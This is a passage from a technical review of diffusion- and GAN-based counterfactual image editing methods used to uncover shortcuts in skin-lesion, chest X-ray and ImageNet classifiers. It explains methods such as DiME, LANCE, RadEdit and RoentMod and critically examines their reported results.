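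Other cues came from the skin around the lesion. Hair usually accompanied benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes malignant ones in photographs. Skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict a benign lesion, while brown spots on the surrounding skin affected different systems differently. DeGrave and colleagues call the relevance of such cues debatable, because brown spots may reflect sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma, and hair or grooves may indicate where on the body the lesion is. They are more critical of the systems' responses to lighting and color balance, which almost certainly reflect how people took or processed the pictures.

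Darker surrounding skin pushed all five systems toward a malignant prediction. This happened most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images can't show whether the systems were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be a concern, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

Relying on medically sound cues did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma's judgments agreed best with the dermatologists', but other systems were more accurate. None of the five systems performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs they had not trained on.

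### Checking a cue on real images

DeGrave and colleagues also tested one of the named attributes without a GAN. The dermatologists had often noted that the surrounding skin was pinker in one version of a pair, so the researchers used a formula to shift the colors of 20,260 real dermoscopic images. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as in the generated pairs. Since the formula can't add hair or redraw a lesion, this is good evidence that both models respond to the color itself. The test doesn't confirm the effects of the other attributes, which are harder to change by formula.

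The test also shows that counting how often experts mention an attribute does not measure its importance. Experts noted the difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the color shift changed DeepDerm's score the most, lowering it by 0.17.

The researchers also retrained some generators and found that the same attributes changed, so the results do not seem to depend on a single training run. A bias common to all such generators could still affect every run.

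### What can escape the experts

A search without a prepared list can still miss a shortcut if nobody can put it into words. Lang and colleagues found coordinates whose visible effects the experts could not clearly describe or explain. DeGrave and colleagues concede that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to AI systems. They also weakened the penalty for departing from the original image until people could see the differences between versions. This made annotation possible but probably favored attributes that people notice over subtler ones that might also change the prediction.

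Experts don't reliably spot generator artifacts either. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists distinguished real chest X-rays from GAN-generated ones with 66.2% accuracy, and they did not recognize the generated ones significantly better than by guessing. Doctors who screen generated images will therefore catch obvious faults but may miss artifacts that affect a classifier. *When expertise fails*, a study of generated images of the skin condition vitiligo, notes that the field lacks standard tests of whether a synthetic medical image is biologically valid or just looks plausible.

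*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review by Fahad, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), nonetheless describes interpretable frameworks such as StylEx as gaining traction. It repeats the warning that StylEx does not establish causes, and reports no new test of the method's findings.

StylEx is also limited to images that a StyleGAN can generate well. Lang and colleagues report that it suits standardized images such as chest X-rays but can perform poorly when backgrounds, poses and distances vary, as in ordinary photographs of skin. Training each model took them eight days on four specialized processors. For more varied images, researchers have turned to diffusion models, which can also use the classifier's response to guide an edit.

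## Diffusion edits steered by the classifier under test

StylEx trains a new GAN for every classifier it explains. A diffusion model needs training only once for a given kind of image, because the classifier guides it later, as it turns noise into a picture. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME, which they believed was the first such method, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). They tested it on classifiers that judged whether the people in CelebA photographs were smiling or young.

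### The guided step

The program first adds noise to the photograph part of the way, which hides details such as the mouth but leaves the pose and the outline of the face. It then removes the noise in small steps. Without guidance, each step draws the next image at random from a bell curve centered on the diffusion model's estimate, μ_t, with variance V_t. Guidance shifts the center:

x_{t−1} = μ_t − V_t·∇L + √V_t·z

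Here z is fresh random noise, and ∇L is the gradient of the weighted loss from earlier, which combines the classifier's score for the old label with the distance from the original. Suppose μ_t gives one pixel a brightness of 0.50, V_t is 0.01, and the pixel's entry in the gradient is −8, so brightening the pixel would lower the loss. The step then centers that pixel on 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58.

The amount of noise added at the start limits how much the edit can change the image. DiME adds noise up to step 60 of 200, so the coarse structure of the face survives.

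### Classifiers and noisy images

An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy image is a poor guide for editing. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied their classifier directly to the noisy images, only 19.7% of the edits changed its prediction, compared with 8.6% when they added and removed noise without guidance.

DiME solves the problem by having the diffusion model generate a clean image from the current noisy one at every step, without guidance, and computing the classifier's gradient on the clean image. The noisy image x_t and the clean image x₀ are related by x_t = √ᾱ_t·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε. If the noise ε stays fixed, a small change in x_t changes x₀ by 1/√ᾱ_t times as much, so DiME multiplies the gradient by 1/√ᾱ_t before applying it to x_t. With this correction, 97.9% of edits succeeded. The method is slow because generating the clean images takes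 60 denoising steps at the start, then 59, and so on, or about 1,800 in all for one edited face.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the finished picture with a one-step estimate. Solving the same relation for the clean image gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. Early in the process x̂₀ is blurry, since it averages over the many clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, but it costs only one use of the model. Their method, DVCE, also rescales the gradients of the classifier and of the distance to the same length before weighting them. The same two weights then work for different images and classifiers, which otherwise need separate tuning.

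*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) changes the inputs to the diffusion process rather than its individual steps. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text fully determine the picture. The method generates a complete picture, runs the classifier on it, traces the gradient back through every denoising step, and adjusts the starting noise and the text encoding. Twenty rounds of this produce one counterfactual. The classifier receives only finished images, and the method works on any collection of natural photographs without training another generator.

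### Adversarial patterns

Counterfactual edits need a diffusion model because following the classifier's gradient alone can reverse a prediction without visibly changing the image. Tiny changes to many pixels add up. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose the classifier's logit changes by 0.01, on average, per unit of brightness, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Moving every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, in whichever direction raises the logit adds about 5.9 to it, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 95%.

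A diffusion model tends to remove adversarial patterns because they look more like noise than like anything in a natural photograph. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein point out that other researchers had already used diffusion models to clean these patterns out of images.

Even with the denoised estimate, this protection is incomplete. When Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues guided their diffusion model with Swin, an accurate ImageNet classifier, the edited pictures hardly differed from the originals. They therefore added a second, robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial patterns, whose gradients follow visible features more closely. The program follows the robust classifier's gradient, but if that gradient is more than 30 degrees from the tested classifier's, the program first rotates it to 30 degrees. A small step in the rotated direction still makes 87% (cos 30°) of the progress of an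 equally long step along the tested classifier's own gradient.

The helper makes the pictures readable but weakens them as evidence about the tested classifier, since some of the visible changes may reflect what the helper has learned. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) included a test on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The helper still steered the pictures in meaningful directions, although the random network assigned the target label to none of them. With six trained classifiers, between 45% and 99% of the edits reached the target label.

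Later methods do not use the helper. DiG-IN averages the loss over 16 random crops of each picture, with a little noise added, which concentrates the gradient on the object. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) finds the region that matters most to the prediction, then prunes the tested classifier's own gradient.

Väth and colleagues also ran other classifiers on the edited pictures, reasoning that an adversarial pattern would fool only the classifier it was made for. This check can mislead in a search for shortcuts, because classifiers trained on the same data may share a shortcut, and an edit that exploits it would then pass. If only the tested classifier uses the shortcut, the edit would fail the check and look like an adversarial pattern.

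### Where two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also search for pictures on which two classifiers f and g differ, by maximizing

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f(y | x) is the probability that f gives to class y for picture x. The search starts from an ordinary generated photograph of the class. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein compared CLIP, which classified pictures by matching them with the names of the ImageNet categories, with ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

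CLIP responded to parts of the category names. It labeled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It labeled a picture of outer space with the words "space bar" in front as "space bar", the key on a keyboard. These cues come from the wording of the categories more than from a correlation in labeled training data, but they mislead the classifier in the same way. Replacing ConvNeXt with a different ImageNet classifier produced the same errors.

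The researchers then searched a large public collection of web images and found many real bridges and spoons that CLIP mislabeled in the predicted way. The waffle result was less distinctive because ConvNeXt also mislabeled some real waffles as waffle irons. Only a few real pictures matched the "space bar" pattern. In ImageNet's test photographs, CLIP labeled seven of 50 viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges. When DiG-IN edited such photographs until CLIP labeled them viaducts, the shape of the arch changed, so CLIP seems to separate the two categories by shape.

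A generated picture gave the researchers a specific failure to look for, which they then confirmed in real photographs. No one had to list "stone bridge" as a possible problem beforehand. However, the search can't find failures involving objects that Stable Diffusion can't draw.

### Neurons that respond to the background

The same program can edit an image to maximize or minimize the activity of a single neuron in the classifier. An earlier study had labeled neurons in a ResNet-50 as "core" if they responded to the object and "spurious" if they responded to something else. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein edited the backgrounds of animal photographs while keeping the animals nearly fixed. Increasing the activity of one spurious neuron linked to fiddler crabs added sand, and decreasing it removed the sand. A neuron linked to prairie chickens had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence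 in the animal's label rose or fell sharply with the background.

To measure this, they calculated the share of each neuron's activity that came from outside the animal's outline in the edited pictures. It was 77% to 86% for four spurious neurons and 31% to 50% for four core ones. Holding the animal fixed inflates these figures, because the program can raise a neuron's activity only by changing the background. The gap between the two groups is therefore more informative than either range alone.

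Another test used combinations of neurons that other work had linked to harmful shortcuts. The program changed the surface of the water in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, and the classifier then labeled both "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembling a shark had appeared.

DiG-IN's ordinary counterfactuals, which change one class into another, need more caution because each edit begins by replacing the class name in a text description of the photograph with the new one. Some of the features that appear may come from what Stable Diffusion associates with the new name, whether or not the classifier uses them. The edits did look more realistic than DVCE's in a study where 30 participants rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, after the researchers had excluded edits that failed to reach high confidence.

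### Measuring correlated changes

Researchers often give counterfactual methods better scores for changing fewer attributes per edit. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that this can favor the wrong method. If a smile classifier also relies on high cheekbones and lipstick, an edit that changes all three attributes scores worse than one that changes only the smile, even though it reveals more of what the classifier uses.

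Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares the changes with the correlations in the data. For an edit M_q that targets attribute q, such as smiling, a separate network O_a checks each picture for another attribute a before and after:

δ_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) − O_a(x)

This is 1 if the attribute appeared, −1 if it disappeared and 0 if nothing changed. Across all successful edits, the program computes the correlation c′_qa between the changes in q and the changes in a. It then compares that with the correlation c_qa between the two labels in the real photographs:

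Correlation Difference = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|

A lower value is better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE, an older method that edits a generator's latent coordinates, scored 2.36. DiME had looked clearly better by the number of changed attributes, with 3.72 against DiVE's 4.63.

The metric treats the correlations among CelebA's labels as the right answer, but a classifier need not rely on every correlation in its training data. The diffusion model learned from the same photographs, so it could reproduce those correlations regardless of what the classifier does. The edits could therefore score well by reflecting the data accurately, even if they misrepresent the classifier.

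### FastDiME and planted shortcuts

An edit that reverses a diagnosis may both remove a pacemaker and alter the heart, so an expert has to judge which change mattered. Weng and colleagues therefore steer their method, FastDiME, with a shortcut detector instead of the disease classifier under test.

FastDiME speeds up DiME by computing the gradient on the one-step estimate x̂₀ and applying it to the noisy image without backpropagating through the diffusion model. Editing 1,000 faces took 36 minutes, compared with 12 hours and 10 minutes for DiME. Adding masks to protect the rest of the picture raised the time to 46 minutes.

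The program makes these masks itself. At each step it compares x̂₀ with the original photograph and sets the mask M_t to 1 where the two differ noticeably and to 0 elsewhere. It then combines the edited image with a copy of the original that carries the same amount of noise:

x_t (new) = M_t·x_t (edited) + (1 − M_t)·x_t (original)

Masking begins halfway through denoising because x̂₀ is too blurry before that. The mask confines an edit to the places where the edit has already made a clear change, which suits small objects such as pacemakers. It treats intended and unintended changes of the same size the same way. To reduce the risk that removing a pacemaker would also remove signs of heart disease, Weng and colleagues trained their medical shortcut detectors only on patients who had the disease.

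They tested the procedure on classifiers whose reliance on the shortcut they could control. For each of four tasks, they built three training sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive cases had the shortcut, and trained a ResNet-18 on each set. The 50% set was fully balanced. They then took a balanced set of test images, added the shortcut where it was missing and removed it where it was present, and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

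| Task | Shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The measured effect rose with the planted correlation in all four tasks. Performance on real images supports this result. The pacemaker classifier trained on the 100% set had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same correlation and 0.58 on balanced ones, while the classifier trained on balanced data scored 0.72 and 0.73 on the same two test sets.

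However, the effect was not zero in the balanced condition. Weng and colleagues compared the edited images with the originals instead of with reconstructions, so artifacts may account for part of it. In that condition, adding or removing a pacemaker moved the average prediction by 0.02 or less, so the 0.12 reported for pacemakers consists mainly of increases and decreases that cancel in the signed average. In the 100% condition, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26, as expected if the classifier relied on it as a shortcut. The results for faces are less reassuring because, with balanced training, adding a smile and removing one moved the average prediction in the same direction, which reliance on the smile alone would not produce.

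The size of the effect is also hard to compare between tasks. In the 100% condition, the AUC of both the drain classifier and the age classifier fell by 0.33 when they were moved to balanced test images, but the probe measured an effect of 0.13 for the drain and 0.32 for the smile. Removing drains lowered the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. This difference could arise because the edits didn't fully remove the drains. A hospital could use such a probe to rank several classifiers for one shortcut, but it could not conclude from a small effect that the shortcut is harmless.

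### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly try to confine the edit or make it easier to name. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the tested classifier's gradients to set two masks that adapt during denoising, and needs no extra training. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) aims to make counterfactual generation practical for foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

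Other researchers use generated images to repair classifiers. Weng and colleagues suggest adding shortcut counterfactuals to the training data, and others have generated counterexamples to combat Clever Hans behavior in image classifiers.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* addresses the difficulty of classifying noisy images by building a classifier into the diffusion model. One layer of the denoising network, called a concept bottleneck, is trained to predict named attributes such as "smiling" from the noisy image. A user switches an attribute on or off, and the rest of the network generates the edited image. A mask computed from the gradient keeps other regions close to the original.

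The researchers compared this with a version of DVCE on edits that added a smile to CelebA faces. The average pixel difference from the original fell from 0.0227 to 0.0156, and the share of pictures so damaged that a face detector failed fell from 3.84% to 2.44%. The share of edits that succeeded also fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.9%.

The method has two disadvantages for finding shortcuts. It can change only attributes labeled in the training data, and it tends not to produce combinations that are rare there, such as the women with facial hair mentioned earlier. It added the beard in 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the DVCE version, whose results looked less plausible. The researchers present this avoidance of rare combinations as a strength, and it does help keep the pictures realistic. But a tester needs such combinations to find out whether a classifier responds to beards or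 to apparent gender. The evidence also comes only from CelebA.

### One sufficient change

A counterfactual found by this kind of search shows one set of changes that was enough to reverse one prediction, but it does not list everything the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels a portrait "old" with a score of −1, where any score above 0 means "young". Removing the glasses would add 1.5 to the score, darkening the hair would add 1.2, and smoothing the skin would add 2. Any one of these changes would reverse the prediction. A program that penalizes changed pixels will probably remove the glasses, because they cover the smallest area, even though smoothing the skin has the largest effect. Which counterfactual the search finds therefore depends on the distance measure as well as on the classifier.

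Repeating the search helps somewhat. DiME uses random noise, so each run can edit the same face differently. Over five runs, the average dissimilarity between edits was 0.213 on a standard perceptual scale, compared with 0.044 for DiVE. But Jeanneret and colleagues included failed edits in that figure, and two edits can look different while changing the same cue.

Continuing an edit after the prediction has changed brings in more cues. When DiME stopped as soon as the prediction changed, the classifier gave the new class an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.92 when DiME ran to the end. The longer edit may show cues that the shorter one left out, but it may also contain changes that weren't needed to change the prediction.

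The objection does not undermine a positive finding, provided that the edit is free of artifacts and the tester isolates the change. The altered water was enough to produce "great white shark", whatever else that classifier uses. But the objection does mean that an edit is not evidence that the unchanged parts of the picture don't matter. A tester can find out whether the hair matters in the portrait only by changing it.

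## Named edits to real photographs and X-rays

To change only the hair in a portrait, a tester can describe the change to a text-to-image model instead of using the target model to guide the edit. However, it is hard to make the text-to-image model edit a specific photograph rather than generate a new one.

### Turning a photograph back into noise

Inversion means finding starting noise from which a diffusion model would generate a given photograph. If the sampler adds no fresh noise at each step, the steps are fixed calculations, and a program can run them in reverse, from photograph to noise. The program then changes the description, for example from "brown hair" to "gray hair", and runs the steps forward again.

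The reversal is only approximate, and Pérez-García and colleagues note that structures unrelated to the edit can change shape, size or position. Their X-ray editor, RadEdit, therefore uses a variant called DDPM inversion, which stores the noise for every step. A denoising step has the form

x_{t−1} = μ_t + σ_t·z_t

where μ_t is the model's estimate given the description, σ_t is the size of the noise, and z_t is normally random. The program first makes a series of increasingly noisy copies of the original, x̂_1 to x̂_T. It then calculates the noise that leads from each copy to the next cleaner one:

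z_t = (x̂_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.62 in the cleaner copy, the model's estimate is 0.50 and σ_t is 0.1. The program stores z_t = (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.1 = 1.2. If the new description raises the estimate to 0.55, the edited pixel becomes 0.55 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.67. The stored noise thus carries over details that the description leaves out. If the description stays the same, the steps reproduce the original.

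Most editors also use guidance to make the new description take effect. The model estimates the noise with the description (ε_c) and without it (ε_0), and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_0 + w·(ε_c − ε_0)

With w = 1, the program simply follows the description. RadEdit uses w = 15, and this stronger guidance amplifies everything the model associates with the description, including associations the tester did not intend.

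### Editing one part of a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the choice of edit as well as the editing. Their program works in five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words, for instance as a woman wearing a seat belt in the back of a car.
2. A small language model, LLaMA-7B, changes one part of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, such as a painting instead of a photo. It had learned the task from about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.
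3. A text filter rejects changes that are too close in meaning to the true label, which has to stay the same, or to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion inverts the photograph and redraws it to fit the new caption. The program tries six settings for how much of the original layout to preserve.
5. An image filter rejects pictures that did not change in the way the caption did.

The image filter relies on CLIP, which converts pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. If ΔI is the change in the picture's list and ΔT the change in the caption's, then

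score = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

The score is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cutoff was 0.2.

Prabhu and colleagues started from 750 photographs in 15 ImageNet categories where earlier work had found heavy reliance on context. The program produced 781 edited pictures from them. They also tested reconstructions, and edits in which a simpler program replaced a random word of the caption.

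| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | Random word replaced | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions had almost no effect on accuracy, so inversion and redrawing alone do not explain the drops of 4 to 8 percentage points, but wrong labels might. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edits, and for about 5% the original label no longer seemed plausible. In one picture labeled "space bar", the program replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar, so a good classifier should change its answer. If 5% of all the edits had this fault, it would account for about 4 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and could account for all of ConvNeXt's. The 5% is a rough estimate from a small sample,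 but it is too close to the size of the drops to ignore. The program also made more edits for some categories than for others, which gives those categories extra weight in the edited set.

Prabhu and colleagues compared the types of edit by the absolute change in the classifier's confidence in the true label, rather than by accuracy, so rises and falls both count. Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes in the type of picture. Raters also gave background edits the lowest scores for making the requested change (3.3 out of 5, against 3.7 overall), because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. A background edit that damages the object would lower confidence for a reason unrelated to the background.

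To find specific shortcuts, the researchers grouped similar edits within a category and examined the groups with the largest effects on ResNet-50. Replacing a car with a bus changed the model's confidence in "seat belt" by 31 percentage points on average, although the vehicle is barely visible. Recoloring the surroundings of howler monkeys changed its confidence by 40 points. These figures probably overstate the typical effect because they come from the most extreme groups. Another diagnostic dataset independently supports the monkey result.

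Another example is less convincing than it looks. When the program replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50's confidence in "dogsled" fell from 53% to almost nothing, and its top answer became "standard schnauzer". The researchers suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. But ImageNet also has categories for dog breeds, and the classifier has to divide 100% of its confidence among all its categories. "Standard schnauzer" correctly describes part of the edited picture, so the classifier may have recognized the sled and still ranked the dogs higher.

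The generator's own associations led it to change more of the picture than the caption edit specified. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. Changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also changed her clothes.

LANCE used a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Current editors take a photograph and a written instruction, so they don't need a caption of the original. Chen and colleagues (2026) used such editors for face edits, and Ruck and colleagues (2026) used them for some weather edits, but unintended changes remained a problem.

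### Why the drain disappears with the collapsed lung

An unintended edit to an X-ray can remove a cue that the tester wants to keep. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, using radiology reports or lists of findings as descriptions. To remove a collapsed lung, they changed the description to "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal X-ray. X-rays described this way rarely show a chest drain, so the difference between ε_c and ε_0 includes the absence of a drain, and guidance amplifies that difference. When the researchers edited an X-ray as LANCE does, with one description for the whole image, the drain disappeared along with the collapsed lung, and the image lost contrast.

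An existing method, DiffEdit, restricts the edit to one region, but this did not reliably solve the problem. DiffEdit works out the region from the descriptions, and it often selected the drain along with the collapsed lung, or instead of it. Its regions had an overlap score of only 18.4 out of 100 with those drawn by experts. Even with an expert's outline, it could leave a visible seam at the border.

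RadEdit uses two masks, both of which come with the dataset or from an expert. The edit mask, m_edit, is 1 over the collapsed lung and 0 elsewhere, and it limits where guidance applies:

ε = ε_0 + m_edit·w·(ε_c − ε_0)

The keep mask, m_keep, is 1 over the drain. After each step, the program restores that area from the noisy copy of the original:

x_{t−1} (new) = m_keep·x̂_{t−1} + (1 − m_keep)·x_{t−1}

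The model denoises the area outside both masks without a description, so it can blend the borders but has no instruction to remove anything.

The method assumes that the disease and the shortcut are in different parts of the image. An X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, so a drain can appear over the collapsed lung. Restoring the drain also restores whatever is visible behind it. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that edits to a single structure may fail when structures overlap, and suggest editing three-dimensional CT scans and computing X-rays from them.

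### Testing models for COVID-19 and collapsed lungs

In both tests the edit is meant to remove the disease, so an unchanged prediction suggests a shortcut. It can also mean that the edit failed, because if the disease is still visible, the classifier's prediction is correct. To reduce this risk, the researchers discarded edits that scored below 0.2 on a version of LANCE's image filter built for X-rays and radiology reports.

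The COVID-19 test reproduced a known mistake in data collection. All positive X-rays came from one collection and all negative ones from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or by how the image was framed. The researchers made 2,774 edited X-rays by removing the signs of disease inside expert-drawn boxes and leaving everything outside the boxes unchanged.

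In the collection used for collapsed lungs, only 1% of X-rays show a drain without a collapsed lung. The real test set had just 16 such X-rays, so the margin of error on a measured accuracy is roughly 20 percentage points either way. Editing produced about 630 such X-rays, which cuts the margin to about 3 points. That margin covers only chance variation, not faults in the edits.

Each test also included a second model that had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

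| Disease removed | Model's training | Real test set | Edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from the same collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | Drains almost always accompany the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Another collection, with practice in outlining the collapsed lung | 93.7% | 81.7% |

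The second model takes the place of a reconstruction control, because it should also have failed if artifacts or leftover signs of disease had caused the failures. For COVID-19, it labeled 76% of the edited X-rays healthy, while the model trained on biased data labeled 94.5% of them positive. Leftover disease can't plausibly explain most of that difference. The drain model lost 75.4 percentage points, and its more robust counterpart lost 12.0. If faulty edits caused all of the smaller loss and affected both models equally, the drain would still account for about 63 points.

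The edited sets contain only healthy cases, whereas the real sets also contain disease, so a model that always predicted "healthy" would score 100% on the edited sets. An artifact that pushed the second model toward "healthy" would therefore raise its score, which makes the close match between 74.4% and 76.0% less reassuring than it seems. But such an artifact could not explain why the biased models kept predicting disease.

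The tests also differ in how precisely they identify the shortcut. The drain has its own mask, while the COVID-19 test preserves everything that distinguishes one hospital's X-rays from another's. To find out whether the side markers or the framing mattered, a tester would have to edit each separately.

### Adding abnormalities to healthy lungs

Pérez-García and colleagues also tested two models that outline the lungs, one trained on a small set of mostly healthy patients and the other on a larger set with many abnormalities. The researchers added edema (fluid in the lungs), pacemakers or consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) to healthy X-rays. The edits were not supposed to move the lung's edge, so the original outlines could serve as the correct answers. The scores measure overlap with those outlines, where 100 is perfect.

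| X-rays | Trained on mostly healthy lungs | Trained on varied abnormalities |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Edema added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The evidence for a specific weakness is thinner for pacemakers. The pacemaker edits lowered the first model's score by 12.4 points and the second's by 8.2, so only about a third of the first model's loss is specific to training on healthy lungs. Part of the shared loss may come from edits that unintentionally shifted the edge of the lung. The models differ more when the error is measured as the distance between outlines, which rose by 43.7 for the first and 17.9 for the second. In the example images, the first model's outline went around the pacemaker, excluding it from the lung.

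To measure how well different editing methods preserve the lungs, the researchers added edema and scored the second model against the original outlines. The overlap was 93.9 with RadEdit's masks and DDPM inversion, 86.2 with the masks and the simpler inversion, and about 80 with LANCE's method under either inversion. Both the masks and the choice of inversion therefore matter. RadEdit still cannot handle an enlarged heart, because that edit would change the correct outline of the lungs.

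### Adding one finding to a normal X-ray

Masks take an expert time to draw, and *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by combining two existing models, a generator trained on X-rays and an image editor for ordinary pictures. RoentMod runs the noising process about 40% of the way on a normal X-ray, then removes the noise while following a short description such as "edema". An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

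The researchers wanted to know whether models that look for many diseases at once treat one disease as evidence of another. They first checked the generator by requesting each of eight findings in 100 normal X-rays. Two readers, at least one of them a board-certified radiologist, each examined 400 of the results without knowing what the researchers had requested. They judged 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the X-rays meant to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared less often, so the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

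The 93% figure is generous. The readers saw no real X-rays, so there is no baseline for how often they would have called a real one artificial. They also had no realism scale to fill in. The researchers counted an image as artificial only if a reader's optional notes implied it, and counted the rest as realistic.

Cooke and colleagues then added the six reliable findings to normal X-rays and ran four public models on the edited images: two versions of TorchXRayVision, Google's ELIXR-B, and Ark+. To compare the models, they converted each score to its percentile among that model's scores for a whole collection and reported the median change. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. ELIXR-B's predictions of pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+'s predictions changed least overall, but adding a lung mass raised them for all the other findings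 by 20 to 58 points. The effect was smaller in the TorchXRayVision version trained on a single hospital's X-rays than in the one trained on four collections.

### Which of these shortcuts survive?

The generator often added findings that the researchers had not requested. The readers saw an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in 92% of the X-rays with requested edema and in 35% to 50% of those with each of the other requested findings. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may therefore be correct.

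A generator that changes more than the tester requested can make a perfect detector appear to use a shortcut. Suppose a detector of enlarged hearts responds only to heart size, placing normal hearts at the 40th percentile and enlarged ones at the 95th. A tester asks the generator to add pneumonia to 100 X-rays of normal hearts, and it also enlarges the heart in 40 of them. The detector's score rises by 55 percentile points in those 40 and stays the same in the other 60. The average rise is 22 points, so the detector appears to treat pneumonia as a sign of an enlarged heart.

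The median gives a different answer. More than half of the scores did not change, so the median rise is zero. With edema, where the generator enlarges 92 hearts out of 100, the median rise is the full 55 points. Because Cooke and colleagues used the median, their results need sorting:

- Higher predictions of an enlarged heart after adding edema are no evidence of a shortcut. Most of the hearts really were enlarged.
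- Higher predictions of an enlarged heart after adding another finding could survive, since a perfect detector would show no median rise. The margin is thin, though. Each rate comes from only 100 images, so some of the true rates could exceed 50%. The generator may also have enlarged other hearts too little for a reader to mention but enough to raise a model's score.
- Higher predictions of edema are doubtful. Edema appeared unrequested in 46% of the X-rays with a requested enlarged heart. ELIXR-B and Ark+ also predicted edema more strongly whichever finding the researchers added, as they might if the generator left a slight haze on every image.
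- Higher predictions of findings that the generator seldom added by accident are the best candidates. Ark+'s reaction to lung masses is an example, because a general artifact should have affected its response to every edit.

Even the best candidates lack a reconstruction control. The researchers compared edited X-rays with untouched originals, but they could have run the generator with the description of a normal X-ray as a control. The cue may also be misnamed, because nearly all the X-rays with added edema have large hearts. A model that predicts a hernia from them could be reacting to the heart rather than the edema.

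A large change in percentile doesn't always change a diagnosis. Only 0.3% of the X-rays in one of the collections show a hernia. A model that flagged 0.3% of them would flag only scores above the 99.7th percentile, so a patient whose score jumped from the 20th to the 78th would still not be diagnosed with a hernia.

A retraining experiment gives some support from real images. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on one hospital's X-rays plus 136,000 generated ones, and labeled each generated image with the rates at which the readers had seen the unrequested findings. On real X-rays from that hospital, the new model's AUC for edema was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the TorchXRayVision version trained on the same hospital's X-rays. On a Spanish hospital's X-rays, the difference was smaller, 0.81 compared with 0.78. The extra images also taught the model more about what each disease looks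 like, so the gains can't be attributed to removing shortcuts alone. The new model tended to make the opposite mistake, underrating one finding when another was present, because each generated image was made to show a single finding.

### Replacing the description with fields

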